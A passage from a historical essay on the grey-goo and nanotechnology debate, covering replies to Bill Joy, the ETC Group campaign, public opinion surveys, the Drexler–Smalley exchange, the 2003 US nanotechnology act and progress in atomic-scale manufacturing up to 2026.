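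Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences could keep up. When viruses first appeared, people feared they might destroy the networks they spread through. In practice, he wrote, the harm they did was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks, though he gave no source for the figure. He conceded that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that this made his case stronger, because people would fight a deadly replicator much harder. The weakness of this argument is that a deadly replicator might not leave room for trial and error. Programmers learned to stop viruses by suffering thousands of attacks and repairing the damage, and they could switch off an infected computer and restore its files from a copy.

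Max More, the extropian founder, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, written in May 2000, and said that adding enforcement would turn it into a frightening dystopia. The world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect, so he saw no prospect of stopping every company, government and hidden group from working on something more useful and easier to hide. He later developed his view that blocking a technology has downsides too into a general rule, the proactionary principle.

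### Whether a ban favours the careless

The Foresight Institute had already argued in its guidelines that a ban would drive research underground. In the institute's press release of June 2000, Ralph Merkle also repeated Drexler's argument that democracies should develop nanotechnology first, saying that they needed a vigorous research programme partly "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes".

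This is a serious objection to a ban that only law-abiding people obey, but it assumes that evaders could finish the work without everyone else. They would have fewer trained colleagues, fewer instruments to buy and fewer published results to copy, so a ban could slow them down a great deal. The delay would be worth having only if it held back attackers more than defenders, and neither Joy nor Foresight had evidence about that.

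Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough to build dangerous technologies weakens the case for both a ban and open research. If he is right, a ban is nearly hopeless because one leaked document could undo it, and open research is dangerous because every published result reaches the individuals he feared. Foresight wanted researchers to work openly while reserving the means of building assemblers for responsible developers. That can work only if building an assembler takes more than knowledge, and in that case inspectors enforcing a ban would also have something to look for.

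### Forecasts that leave society out

In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), published within weeks of Joy's essay, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid argued that Joy saw technology racing ahead but overlooked the people who might slow it down. Brown ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Drexler and Merkle had worked on computer simulations of nanomachines, and Duguid studied education and technology at Berkeley. They found it significant that Joy's essay had appeared in *Wired*, which had spent most of a decade celebrating digital technology. Their longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added historical background.

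Brown and Duguid's favourite example was nuclear power. In 1940 a physicist at the California Institute of Technology predicted that families would use uranium to heat their homes and power their cars. As late as 1974, experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100 because of protesters, regulators, accidents and costs. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until European campaigners, Indian farmers and nervous consumers opposed them. Brown and Duguid said that people who forecast technology tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if the first step made all the others easy. Joy's move from molecular circuits to assemblers is a good example of this.

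They also pointed out that every replicator depends on its surroundings. It needs the right food, temperature and energy, and people can often change those conditions. Merkle had told them that artificial replicators would at first be fragile and work only in carefully controlled settings. A virus that kills its victims too quickly destroys its own means of spreading. Human victims, unlike seaweed, can also organise against it.

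Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy is persuasive about companies. Joy had described commercial pressure as pushing in only one direction, but companies also have customers, insurers and shareholders who can make them stop. The reply is much less persuasive about individuals, because nobody can boycott a lone attacker, and the protests that stopped Monsanto, the agricultural company, from working on sterile seeds would not have stopped someone working in secret. Brown and Duguid answered that laboratories watch one another closely, which would make a dangerous release less likely and easier to trace. This scrutiny would help less against a laboratory nobody knows about than against a careless colleague or a known rival.

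Brown and Duguid were less convincing when they claimed that warnings prevent the disasters they describe. The economist Thomas Malthus had calculated in 1798 that unchecked population would grow 256-fold by about 2000, while food production could grow only ninefold. In their first reply, Brown and Duguid suggested that Malthus's warning had helped to prevent the famine he predicted. In the second, they said he was wrong because farming improved and city life led people to have smaller families. Farmers and city-dwellers would have made these changes whether or not they had read Malthus. The second reply argues more convincingly that exaggerated threats are themselves harmful. Malthus's figures helped to justify cruel treatment of the poor, and fear of new technology could make civil liberties look expendable. The danger to civil liberties was real in this debate, since Joy's proposed inspections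 and Kurzweil's proposed surveillance would both have reduced people's privacy.

Doubt about forecasts was the right response to Joy's claims about nanotechnology but a poor guide to intelligent machines. Brown and Duguid's own forecast that useful nanotechnology systems were probably decades away has held up much better than Joy's estimate of twenty years. But they also wrote that computer science was about as far as it had ever been from a machine with the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. By the early 2020s, millions of people were holding conversations with programs that had learned language from text. Joy had expected intelligent robots by about 2030, assuming that computers would become a million times as powerful in thirty years, which means doubling every eighteen months.

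Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further. In an article quoted by the Foresight Institute, he argued that people cannot say even in hindsight whether cars have been good for society, so they cannot hope to judge inventions in advance. He wanted to wait and see whether the dangers were more than imaginary. This advice, like Kurzweil's comparison with computer viruses, works only where people can recover from a mistake, as they could with cars.

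### From *Wired* to *Prey*

Joy's critics were mostly fellow technologists, but within three years novelists, campaigners and newspapers had joined the debate. In November 2002 Michael Crichton, the author of *Jurassic Park*, published *Prey*, a thriller in which a company in the Nevada desert loses control of a swarm of tiny machines that evolve and hunt people. In *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*, Phillips (2003) treated Joy, Crichton and a small campaign group in Winnipeg, Canada, as parts of a single attack on nanotechnology.

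The ETC Group, a campaign group that had helped to defeat Monsanto over sterile seeds by naming the technology "terminator", published an eighty-page report, *The Big Down*, in January 2003. The group wanted governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately, because nobody had tested how tiny manufactured particles affect people or the environment. It also said that molecular manufacturing, which Drexler had proposed, should not go ahead even in the laboratory until society had understood and assessed it.

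Press reports tended to conflate a halt to research with a halt to commercial production. Phillips wrote that the group wanted a moratorium on research, without mentioning that the immediate halt applied to commercial production. The trade publication Semiconductor Digest (2003) distinguished between the two, and reported that nanotechnology officials and observers thought the report raised important questions but reached the wrong conclusions. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, in a statement carried by Nanotechnology Now, replied that shutting down molecular nanotechnology would create an unstable black market, the same answer Foresight had given to Joy.

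Grey goo was part of the ETC Group's case, but not the main part. *The Big Down* repeats Drexler's calculation of how fast replicators could multiply. ETC Group's *Green Goo* (2003), a bulletin from the same weeks, calls grey goo plausible, although by March the group's director, Pat Mooney, was telling Phillips that engineered living things were the more realistic threat. By April the argument was much more ordinary. ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) bases its case on untested particles that companies were already putting in sunscreens, including some for babies, and on two studies in which carbon nanotubes damaged the lungs of mice.

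In *Nanotech*, a 2004 press release, the ETC Group says it had been calling for a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles since mid-2002, several months before *Prey* came out. The novel therefore cannot have been the reason for the campaign, though it may have brought it some publicity.

In spring 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology and put "grey goo" in their headlines. He wrote in a newspaper article in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He was worried about harms that nobody had looked for, and mentioned thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects around 1960.

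Some of the scientists' complaints about scare stories could apply to their own side. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, compared *Engines of Creation* with an official American volume on improving human performance and found that both used the methods of science fiction to link present-day chemistry to a transformed world. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University who led a centre on nanotechnology and the environment, told Phillips that inflated promises encouraged equally wild fears. It was unsurprising that a novelist took up the idea after governments and researchers had promised to rebuild the world atom by atom.

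### From grey goo to nanoparticles

The British government responded to the publicity by asking the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, said he was determined to prevent a repeat of what had happened to genetically modified food. The academies published *Nanoscience and Nanotechnologies* in July 2004. They discussed self-copying robots in an annex and found no sign that anyone would be able to make them in the foreseeable future.

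Most of the academies' safety advice was about particles. A substance can behave differently as a very fine powder because more of its atoms are on the surface, and the grains can reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. The academies therefore wanted regulators to treat a familiar chemical as a new substance when a company sold it as nanoparticles. They advised laboratories and factories to handle such particles as if they were hazardous and to release as few as possible into the environment, but they saw no case for a moratorium.

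Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, which appeared soon afterwards, explained the worry using the example of asbestos. Minerals of almost the same composition can be fairly harmless as flat sheets but deadly as tiny tubes, and a carbon nanotube is likewise a rolled-up sheet of graphite. The article added that a ban on all nanoparticles would be absurd, because milk is full of them.

The report gave official backing to an existing concern about particles. The ETC Group had been campaigning about them for two years, and Colvin had said in March 2003 that about a tenth of nanotechnology funding should go to studying toxicity, when the actual amount was negligible. Three weeks before the academies published, the *Nanotech* release noted that people in Europe and North America were discussing the health risks openly, in sharp contrast to a year earlier. Fear of grey goo may have helped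 prompt the inquiry, but the inquiry recommended research and rules for a danger that does not involve self-replication or threaten human survival.

### What the public thought

Many scientists believed that grey goo had turned people against nanotechnology, although none of the three sources below cited a survey. Physics World wrote that the scenario had "triggered much of the public's doubts". Peter Singer, a bioethicist at the University of Toronto, told Phillips that such arguments "certainly exercise the public". Richard Smalley, who later accused Drexler of frightening children, wanted scientists to speak up for the field at every opportunity.

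Newspapers published plenty of articles about the fear of grey goo. Taipei Times (2003) reprinted a long *New York Times* report on the ETC Group's campaign, and in January the campaign site GMWatch (2003) reposted a *Daily Mail* item under the heading "Greygoo Armageddon". But newspaper coverage shows what editors found interesting, not whether the public was afraid. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, noted that several million Americans read publications that regularly covered nanotechnology, while several hundred million did not. He concluded that the public had reacted very little because hardly anyone was aware of the subject. Even the *Green Goo* bulletin questioned whether the word "nanotechnology" meant anything to the public.

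Toumey compared nanotechnology with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings on Harvard's plans for a gene-splicing laboratory, and the city council temporarily banned all such research there. By 1981 six cities in three states had laws regulating it. Nothing comparable had happened to nanotechnology by 2005. Toumey thought it still could, if scientists were reckless or arrogant about risks.

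The survey results support his point about awareness. For the academies' inquiry, pollsters interviewed 1,005 people aged fifteen and over in Great Britain in January 2004, nine months after the headlines about Prince Charles. Only 29 per cent said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19 per cent could give any definition. Of those who could define it, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse. Some people may have remembered a headline about goo but forgotten the name of the technology, though such a vague memory is a poor explanation for a loss of trust.

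*Public Perceptions about Nanotechnology* (Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004) reported the first representative national telephone survey of Americans on the subject, with 1,536 respondents. More than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. Forty per cent expected more benefits than risks, 22 per cent expected more risks, and 38 per cent expected them to be about equal. The interviewers also read out a list of possible dangers and asked which was the most important to avoid. About a third chose the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices, and only about 12 per cent chose the spread of self-copying robots, the grey goo scenario. Each person could choose only one danger, so more than 12 per cent may have been worried about the robots.

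About 60 per cent of the survey's respondents had little trust in business leaders to protect them from the risks, but nothing in the survey connects this distrust to grey goo. There was no earlier survey of the same kind, so nobody can say whether trust fell after Joy's essay or *Prey*. There is therefore no direct evidence that grey goo damaged public trust, and the low awareness makes a large effect unlikely.

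By 2007 scientists were in some ways more worried than the public. *Scientists Worry about Some Risks More Than the Public* (Scheufele et al., 2007) compared a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults with a postal survey of 363 leading nanotechnology researchers. The researchers expected more benefits overall than the public did, but about 30 per cent of them were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20 per cent of the public, and 20 per cent were concerned about new kinds of pollution, compared with 15 per cent of the public. The public worried more about privacy, jobs and an arms race. With genetically modified food and nuclear power, by contrast, experts usually complained that the public was too frightened.

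Most of the scientists Phillips had interviewed in 2003 wanted to prevent a backlash by explaining their work to more people. In *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, Kahan and colleagues (2009) tested how people respond to such information. They randomly divided about 1,850 Americans into two groups. One group read only a brief statement of what nanotechnology is, and the other also read two short paragraphs, one on its possible benefits and one on its possible risks. The researchers had separately measured participants' values, and found that some favoured free markets and clear social ranks while others favoured equality and collective responsibility.

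Without the extra paragraphs, about 61 per cent of people who favoured markets and ranks thought the benefits outweighed the risks, by the researchers' estimate, and so did about the same share of people who favoured equality and collective responsibility. Among those who had read the paragraphs, the figure was 86 per cent for the people who favoured markets and ranks, and 23 per cent for the others. All these readers had seen the same balanced text, so the gap must have come from how they interpreted it. They read it only once, in an online experiment, which is very different from years of public debate, and their opinions may not have lasted. But if the result holds outside the experiment, scientists who tried to calm the public with balanced information could have started the quarrel they wanted to prevent.

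## Drexler, Smalley and the US nanotechnology programme

Richard Smalley wanted the American government to spend heavily on nanotechnology and worried that talk of runaway machines would make that funding harder to win. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and had spent a decade campaigning for a national research programme. He said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in nanotechnology, but in September 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible.

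Drexler replied in 2003 with an open letter on Foresight's website. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed it on 1 December, followed by Smalley's answer and one more letter from each man. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange as a dispute over whether such assemblers could exist.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

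In a chemical reaction, some bonds between atoms break, others form, and the neighbouring atoms shift too. Smalley reasoned that a machine in full control of a reaction would have to hold every atom involved, which would take many tiny fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit together into a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and fail to detach.

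Drexler answered that no proposed assembler had the fingers Smalley described. Since 1981 he had written about positioning reactive molecules rather than individual atoms, and bonds to neighbouring atoms already hold each atom in a molecule in place. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells, also work without gripping every atom.

Smalley took this as a concession that fingers would never work. He then argued that molecules would be even harder to handle than single atoms, because each one contains several atoms that might move out of place. Drexler replied that chemical bonds hold those atoms in place. Drexler's argument was stronger here, since chemists make precise molecules every day without gripping any atoms.

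Stickiness is still a design problem, because a tool must hold its load firmly and then release it. A diagram printed with the letters shows how Drexler hoped to solve it. The tool carries a carbon atom on a double bond and pushes it into the workpiece, where the atom forms new bonds. A double bond has a strong part, which runs straight between the two atoms, and a weaker part, which depends on their electron clouds lining up side by side. The tool twists ninety degrees, so the clouds no longer line up and the weaker part breaks. It then pulls away, breaking the strong part and leaving the carbon behind. The design was theoretical, and Drexler cited no experiment in which anyone had done this.

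### Enzymes and water

In his open letter, Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes only to show that neither needs fingers. Smalley took him to mean that an assembler would use something like an enzyme to do its chemistry. He asked where the enzymes would come from, whether the machine would contain a living cell, and how it would select the right enzyme, hold it correctly and detect damage to it.

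Smalley's main objection was that enzymes need water. A protein is a long chain that folds into a working shape partly because its oily parts turn inwards, away from the water. Without water, many proteins lose that shape. But a machine working in water can't build anything that water would attack. Smalley pointed out that living things make a vast range of materials but no silicon crystals, steel, aluminium or titanium. An assembler that worked in water could therefore make few of the things modern industry depends on, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that he said had "eluded us for centuries".

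This challenge was stronger than the one about fingers, although Smalley overstated both halves of it. Chemists had been running some enzymes in organic solvents since the 1980s. Dry chemistry was also well established and, as Drexler replied, manufacturers already grew diamond and semiconductors from hot gases. But those processes coat a whole surface at once, whereas Drexler needed to add material at one chosen point after another, millions of times.

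### Chemistry by machine

Drexler's second letter described a factory with no enzymes or living cells, in which computers would direct conveyors and positioning devices. It was much like the factory in his 2004 paper with Phoenix. He called its chemistry "machine-phase", in contrast to ordinary chemistry in a liquid, and used "mechanosynthesis" to mean guiding reactions by position.

A chemist working in a liquid has to rely on one part of a molecule being more reactive than the rest, whereas Drexler's machine would control where molecules react by positioning them. Molecules vibrate more than a trillion times a second, so even if the machine performed a million steps a second, a well-aligned pair would have about a million chances to react in each step. Drexler calculated that carefully chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer.

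Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together gives too little control over how they react. Each atom's position takes three numbers to describe, so describing the positions of twenty reacting atoms takes sixty. A rigid arm sets only six, three for a molecule's position and three for its orientation. To give the right product, the atoms have to follow a particular path through all sixty dimensions. Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that a reaction would occur, but said it would usually be the wrong one.

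Many reactions in a flask work reliably even though the chemist controls none of those sixty numbers for any particular molecule, because the forces between the atoms favour one product. The number of dimensions therefore doesn't settle the matter, and whether the forces would do the same in a machine has to be worked out reaction by reaction. Drexler had said that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, an engineer could choose another. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reactions that worked would be anything but "a very, very short list".

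Neither Drexler nor Smalley answered the most important question in their exchange, which was whether enough reactions would work to build a useful machine. Drexler gave general principles and referred readers to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book, but he didn't list enough tested reactions to build one. Smalley gave no reason why the list had to be short. He wrote that Drexler "implicitly" agreed the idea could not work because he had failed to provide a working strategy, but that conclusion does not follow.

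Drexler also wrote that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had survived a decade of scientific scrutiny. Richard Jones, a University of Sheffield physicist who had worked in the field and argued against Drexler's approach, disagreed. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), he wrote that scientists had mostly not examined the details of Drexler's technical work. If Jones was right, the lack of a published refutation is weak evidence that the analysis was correct.

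### How the danger came into it

Both men wanted more nanotechnology research, and each thought the other was putting it at risk. Smalley had written, in a passage Drexler quoted back to him, "We should not let this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream scare us away from nanotechnology." If assemblers were impossible, nobody needed to worry about self-copying machines, and the government could fund other nanotechnology research without that fear.

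Drexler thought that false reassurance would eventually fail and expose scientists to a "destructive backlash". He also argued that the danger was a reason to do the research. If a country failed to develop molecular manufacturing while its rivals went ahead, he said, that would be the equivalent of unilateral disarmament. He asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review, but Smalley's last letter did not mention it.

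Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 middle and high school students near Houston. Beforehand, hundreds had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and he had read the best thirty. Nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty selected essays by students preparing for a talk on nanotechnology are poor evidence about children in general, and children's fears have no bearing on whether a machine could put a carbon atom in the right place.

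The fear also did little visible harm to research budgets. The House of Representatives voted 405 to 19 for a large nanotechnology programme in May 2003, six months after Michael Crichton's *Prey* came out, and surveys soon afterwards found that few people had heard of the subject. Drexler's prediction that a backlash would come when reality contradicted the scientists is harder to test, because nobody has yet built the machines that would prove them wrong.

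### How "molecular manufacturing" became "molecular self-assembly"

The law almost included the independent review that Drexler wanted. In February 2003 Sherwood Boehlert, the New York Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, and Mike Honda, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to give the National Nanotechnology Initiative a permanent basis in law. That spring Christine Peterson of Foresight told the committee that technical experts should study whether molecular manufacturing was feasible.

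On 1 May 2003 the House Committee on Science accepted an amendment from David Wu, an Oregon Democrat, that ordered a study of molecular manufacturing. The text appears in the committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). Reviewers from the National Academy of Sciences were to identify the main barriers to molecular manufacturing and try to reach a consensus on whether it was possible. If they decided it was, they would estimate when it might reach commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, added a study of safety rules for self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, encryption and defensive technologies. Foresight's guidelines covered all of these subjects.

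The House passed the bill on 7 May, as recorded in NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion over three years. Nearly everyone who spoke supported nanotechnology, and the debate centred on its possible effects on society, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP) report *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003). AIP also reported that the Senate was working on its own bill, which would create two research centres instead of ordering the two studies in the House bill.

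That autumn the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association for nanotechnology companies, approached the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee handling the Senate bill. The Alliance complained about the proposed study of molecular manufacturing and self-replicating machines, and asked the government to concentrate on technologies likely to find a market within about fifteen years. Nathan Tinker, its executive vice president, described the approach to the journalist Howard Lovy. *Molecular Nanotechnology* (Rawstern, 2003) quotes Lovy's column at length.

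Both houses of Congress passed a compromise in November 2003, and it became law on 3 December as the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*. The act no longer mentioned molecular manufacturing, and now required the National Research Council to study "the technical feasibility of molecular self-assembly".

In self-assembly, molecules drifting in a liquid settle into a stable pattern by themselves, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice. Nobody doubted it was possible, because chemists and manufacturers already used it. The phrase was similar enough to the original to mislead people who followed the bill closely. On his blog, NanoBot (2003), Lovy wrote that supporters of molecular manufacturing would be happy with the new wording, then retracted this five days later. He also quoted an Alliance newsletter that welcomed the removal of "an elaborate feasibility study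 of Drexler style molecular manufacturing".

Alliance president Mark Modzelewski mocked the idea that a "devious cabal" had removed the study, although his own deputy had described lobbying against it. His explanation to *US News*, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, was that "the legitimate scientific community" had no interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He resigned the following May. According to The New Atlantis' *Notes & Briefs*, several sources said his insults had annoyed the companies he represented.

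The Alliance very probably influenced the wording. One of its officials described asking for the change, the text moved in the direction he wanted, and the newsletter celebrated the result. But nobody has produced an account from McCain's office, and the Senate's bill had never included the study, so the negotiators would have needed persuading to keep it. The magazine exchange cannot have been the cause, because the letters appeared on 1 December, after Congress had passed the final text. Smalley's earlier article and lectures could have had some effect.

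The Alliance got only part of what it wanted. Congress removed the question of whether anyone could build the kind of self-replicating machine Drexler had described, but still asked for advice on how to control self-replicating machines. It kept the safety study, including the items on these machines and their release into nature, and moved it up from within six years to the first review.

The sums were large and grew quickly. The authorisations in the table are limits on what agencies may receive, and Congress votes on the actual money separately.

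| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $464 million | The initiative's first budget request |
| 2004 | $849 million | The budget request |
| 2005 | About $1.1 billion | Spending reported by 11 agencies |
| 2005 to 2008 | About $3.7 billion in total | The act's authorisation for five agencies |

### The National Research Council's answer

The review committee held a workshop in February 2005, with several speakers from Foresight, Zyvex and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) quickly answered the question in the act, finding that self-assembly was feasible for materials and simple devices. It then went on to consider the broader question that Congress had dropped, whether a manufacturing system could build complex products with molecular precision.

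They explained that self-assembly would not be enough because each join between two parts carries a small chance of a mistake, and the chances add up. If one join in a million goes wrong, an object with a million joins has about a 37 per cent chance of being perfect, and an object with a billion joins has about a thousand faults. Living cells and factories limit these faults by checking and sorting parts as they go, which simple self-assembly can't do.

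Drexler's proposed factories might solve this problem, but the committee found them hard to judge. The arguments relied on accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the main ideas in a laboratory. Designers could use computer models to show that the tools would be stable, but not how to make them. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, which turned out to be right, and to contemporary studies of elevators into orbit, which nobody has built.

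The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions such a system could perform, or its speed, error rate and efficiency. Drexler and Smalley had left much the same question open, and the committee supported neither man's certainty. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory experimentally.

In the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, Peterson called the review "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" and guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and Foresight's board, had helped to shape it. She wanted money from the federal initiative to follow, but no large federal programme to build Drexler's factories resulted.

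### Why the money went elsewhere

Adam Keiper, an editor at the journal The New Atlantis, blamed exclusion, arguing that Congress had paid for Drexler's vision but other scientists had received the money. Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican, had told the House that the country was moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". Self-replication had little to do with the few nanotechnology products then on sale, such as stain-resistant trousers. J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who later ran Foresight, gives a similar account to Keiper's in *Where Is My Flying Car?*, arguing that a large central fund gives established scientists a strong reason to discredit outsiders who might claim a share.

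Lovy saw the same contradiction from the industry's side. In NanoBot's *Why won't we take that one small step?* (2003), he complained that companies and officials promised wonders while calling the technology behind many of them impossible. In an open letter to President George W. Bush for the website Edge, Drexler wrote that his descriptions of nanotechnology's long-term prospects had helped motivate the recent investment.

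The exclusion was real, but it explains less than Keiper and Hall suggest. The officials who designed the initiative in the 1990s had already largely ignored Drexler. The change to the 2003 act removed a study rather than a grant, and the National Research Council considered the study's question anyway. Chemists had also doubted Drexler's machines long before there was a billion-dollar budget to defend. Garfinkel (1990), in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, opened a debate on the subject with a part headed "Chemistry says it can't happen".

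The sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who introduced the term "boundary work" in 1983, argued that scientists do it to protect their authority, their independence and their claim on research money. Smalley was doing boundary work when he wrote that he had led Drexler into a room "to talk about real chemistry" and that Drexler had walked out into a "mechanical world". Drexler did it too when he said that Smalley's questions went beyond chemistry into systems engineering, where a chemist's Nobel Prize would count for less. He also traced his programme to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, whose reputation nobody in the field would question. None of this makes either man's chemistry wrong, since people can defend their territory with good arguments.

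Kaplan and Radin (2011) argue in *Bounding an emerging technology* that editors took part in this too. They describe publications such as *Chemical & Engineering News* as "para-scientific media", which are close to scientific journals but also seek a wider audience. They say editors recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into a fight between two camps, and that the resulting controversy influenced policy and research agendas. There is some support for this in *TNT Weekly*, a newsletter of the time quoted by the Foresight Institute. Its writers found that scientists' opinions ranged from Smalley's outright dismissal to acceptance that molecular manufacturing was possible in principle. Most were sceptical, but few rejected it completely and few knew much about it, and a magazine feature "for and against" assemblers left out chemists who were unsure.

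The magazine's role explains only part of what happened, however. Drexler had posted his challenge to Smalley months before the editors printed it, so they did not start the quarrel. They also printed it too late to affect the act. A polarised press may have made it riskier for a young chemist to propose an experiment on mechanosynthesis, but showing this would require evidence from people who considered proposing one and decided against it.

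Jones rejects the idea that there were two sides, and cites a later article by Keiper as an example of this mistake. In his account, "nanotechnology" was a label that governments and businesses placed on many older sciences. The engineer Norio Taniguchi had used the word in 1974 for very precise machining. Chip-makers, physicists studying electrons in tiny spaces, chemists working with powders and biologists studying single molecules all had their own laboratories, journals and leading figures before the funding arrived. The funding then gave them good reason to describe their work as nanotechnology. Sharing the label gave credibility to fields with exciting promises and some glamour to fields that already had products.

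This account best explains where most of the money went. A government announcing a large programme needs people who can start work, and thousands of chemists and materials scientists could, while Drexler had a few supporters with computer models. Jones also thinks that fear of self-copying machines gave mainstream scientists a strong motive to call Drexler's vision impossible in public, so competition for the nanotechnology label and the argument about danger probably reinforced each other.

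The form of the funding also worked against Drexler. He wrote in 2003 that "uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular manufacturing, and that it needed a single engineering effort with parts designed to work together. The act mostly provided for grants to individual researchers and teams, shared laboratories and research centres. Scientists could use such grants to study molecular motors or improve microscopes, but the grants were too small to pay for a molecular factory, and nobody yet knew how to make its parts.

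Infeasibility remains a possible explanation, and it has two versions. Smalley's version, that the laws of chemistry forbid assemblers, is still unproven. The National Research Council's findings support a weaker version, that nobody in the early 2000s had a workable plan for building one. Its committee wrote that the arguments for Drexler's machines "do not yet constitute a research strategy or a research plan". Supporters could fairly reply that developing a plan also costs money, and that Congress had removed a request for a research agenda from its own bill. But other groups did get funding for some of the early experiments, and their results give some idea of how hard the work is.

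### Building with atoms up to 2026

Experimenters could already move single atoms when Drexler and Smalley were arguing. Their main tool was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle so sharp that a current flows between one atom at its tip and the surface below. In 2000 a group led by Saw-Wai Hla used one to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois had covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used the needle to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. Other chemicals could then react only at the bare spots. Australian researchers later used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

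The National Research Council took these results as evidence that no basic law of physics prevents atomic precision, but stressed how slow and difficult the experiments were. It made a rough forecast from the chip industry, whose smallest features were then 90 nanometres wide. If engineers halved that width every five years, it would fall to about a third of a nanometre, roughly the size of an atom, in forty years, or around 2046. The forecast was for patterns on a flat surface, which are much easier to make than a solid machine with moving parts.

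Supporters of molecular manufacturing tried to supply the missing plan. The Foresight Institute (2007) published working papers for a technology roadmap, with chapters on mechanosynthesis, proteins, DNA and the limits of building from the bottom up. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, a five-year grant to attempt mechanosynthesis. His group learned to flip pairs of silicon atoms back and forth by pressing on them, but did not build an assembler. Also in 2008, DARPA, the US military's research agency, backed a group led by Zyvex that was developing the hydrogen method for manufacturing.

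These projects come closest to testing whether exclusion was the main obstacle. They had willing funders, yet progress was still slow. They are weak evidence, though, because the grants were tiny compared with the federal initiative and covered only the first steps. Private work continues. Freitas, who had calculated how fast replicators could consume the biosphere, now runs two companies, Nanofactory Corporation and Nanofactory CBN. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing did not publish a comprehensive description of one experimental path to a first nanofactory until 2025.

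Chemists also learned to make molecules with moving parts. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Bernard Feringa won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for molecular machines, including motors that turn when supplied with energy. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, points out that chemists assembled these machines from ordinary organic compounds rather than placing individual atoms. The machines demonstrate that working machinery can be as small as a molecule, which Smalley had not denied, but not yet that it can manufacture other machines.

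The greatest progress has come on the route Drexler proposed first. In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he set out his plan to start from designed proteins. Scientists could not then predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that designers had an easier task because they could pick sequences that folded predictably and ignore the rest. In November 2003, ten days before his exchange with Smalley appeared, David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported a protein called Top7 with a shape unknown in nature. Its measured structure closely matched the design.

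Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for an AI system that predicts protein structures. By 2026 researchers were using AI to design proteins that attach to chosen targets and enzymes for chosen reactions. Much of the funding came from people who wanted medicines, and a protein designer could win a grant without taking a position on assemblers. The field's success supports Drexler's 1981 judgement that protein design was the place to begin. It also weakens the claim that opposition to his programme held back all the research leading towards it.

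Protein designers have made great progress on the first step of Drexler's plan but have not reached the later ones. Most of their proteins still work in water, as Smalley said they would have to, and nobody has publicly shown protein machines building a dry, hard material such as diamond to an atomic plan. In 2022 Drexler said that researchers were still "in the process of building tools".

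## Transhumanists between faster progress and existential risk

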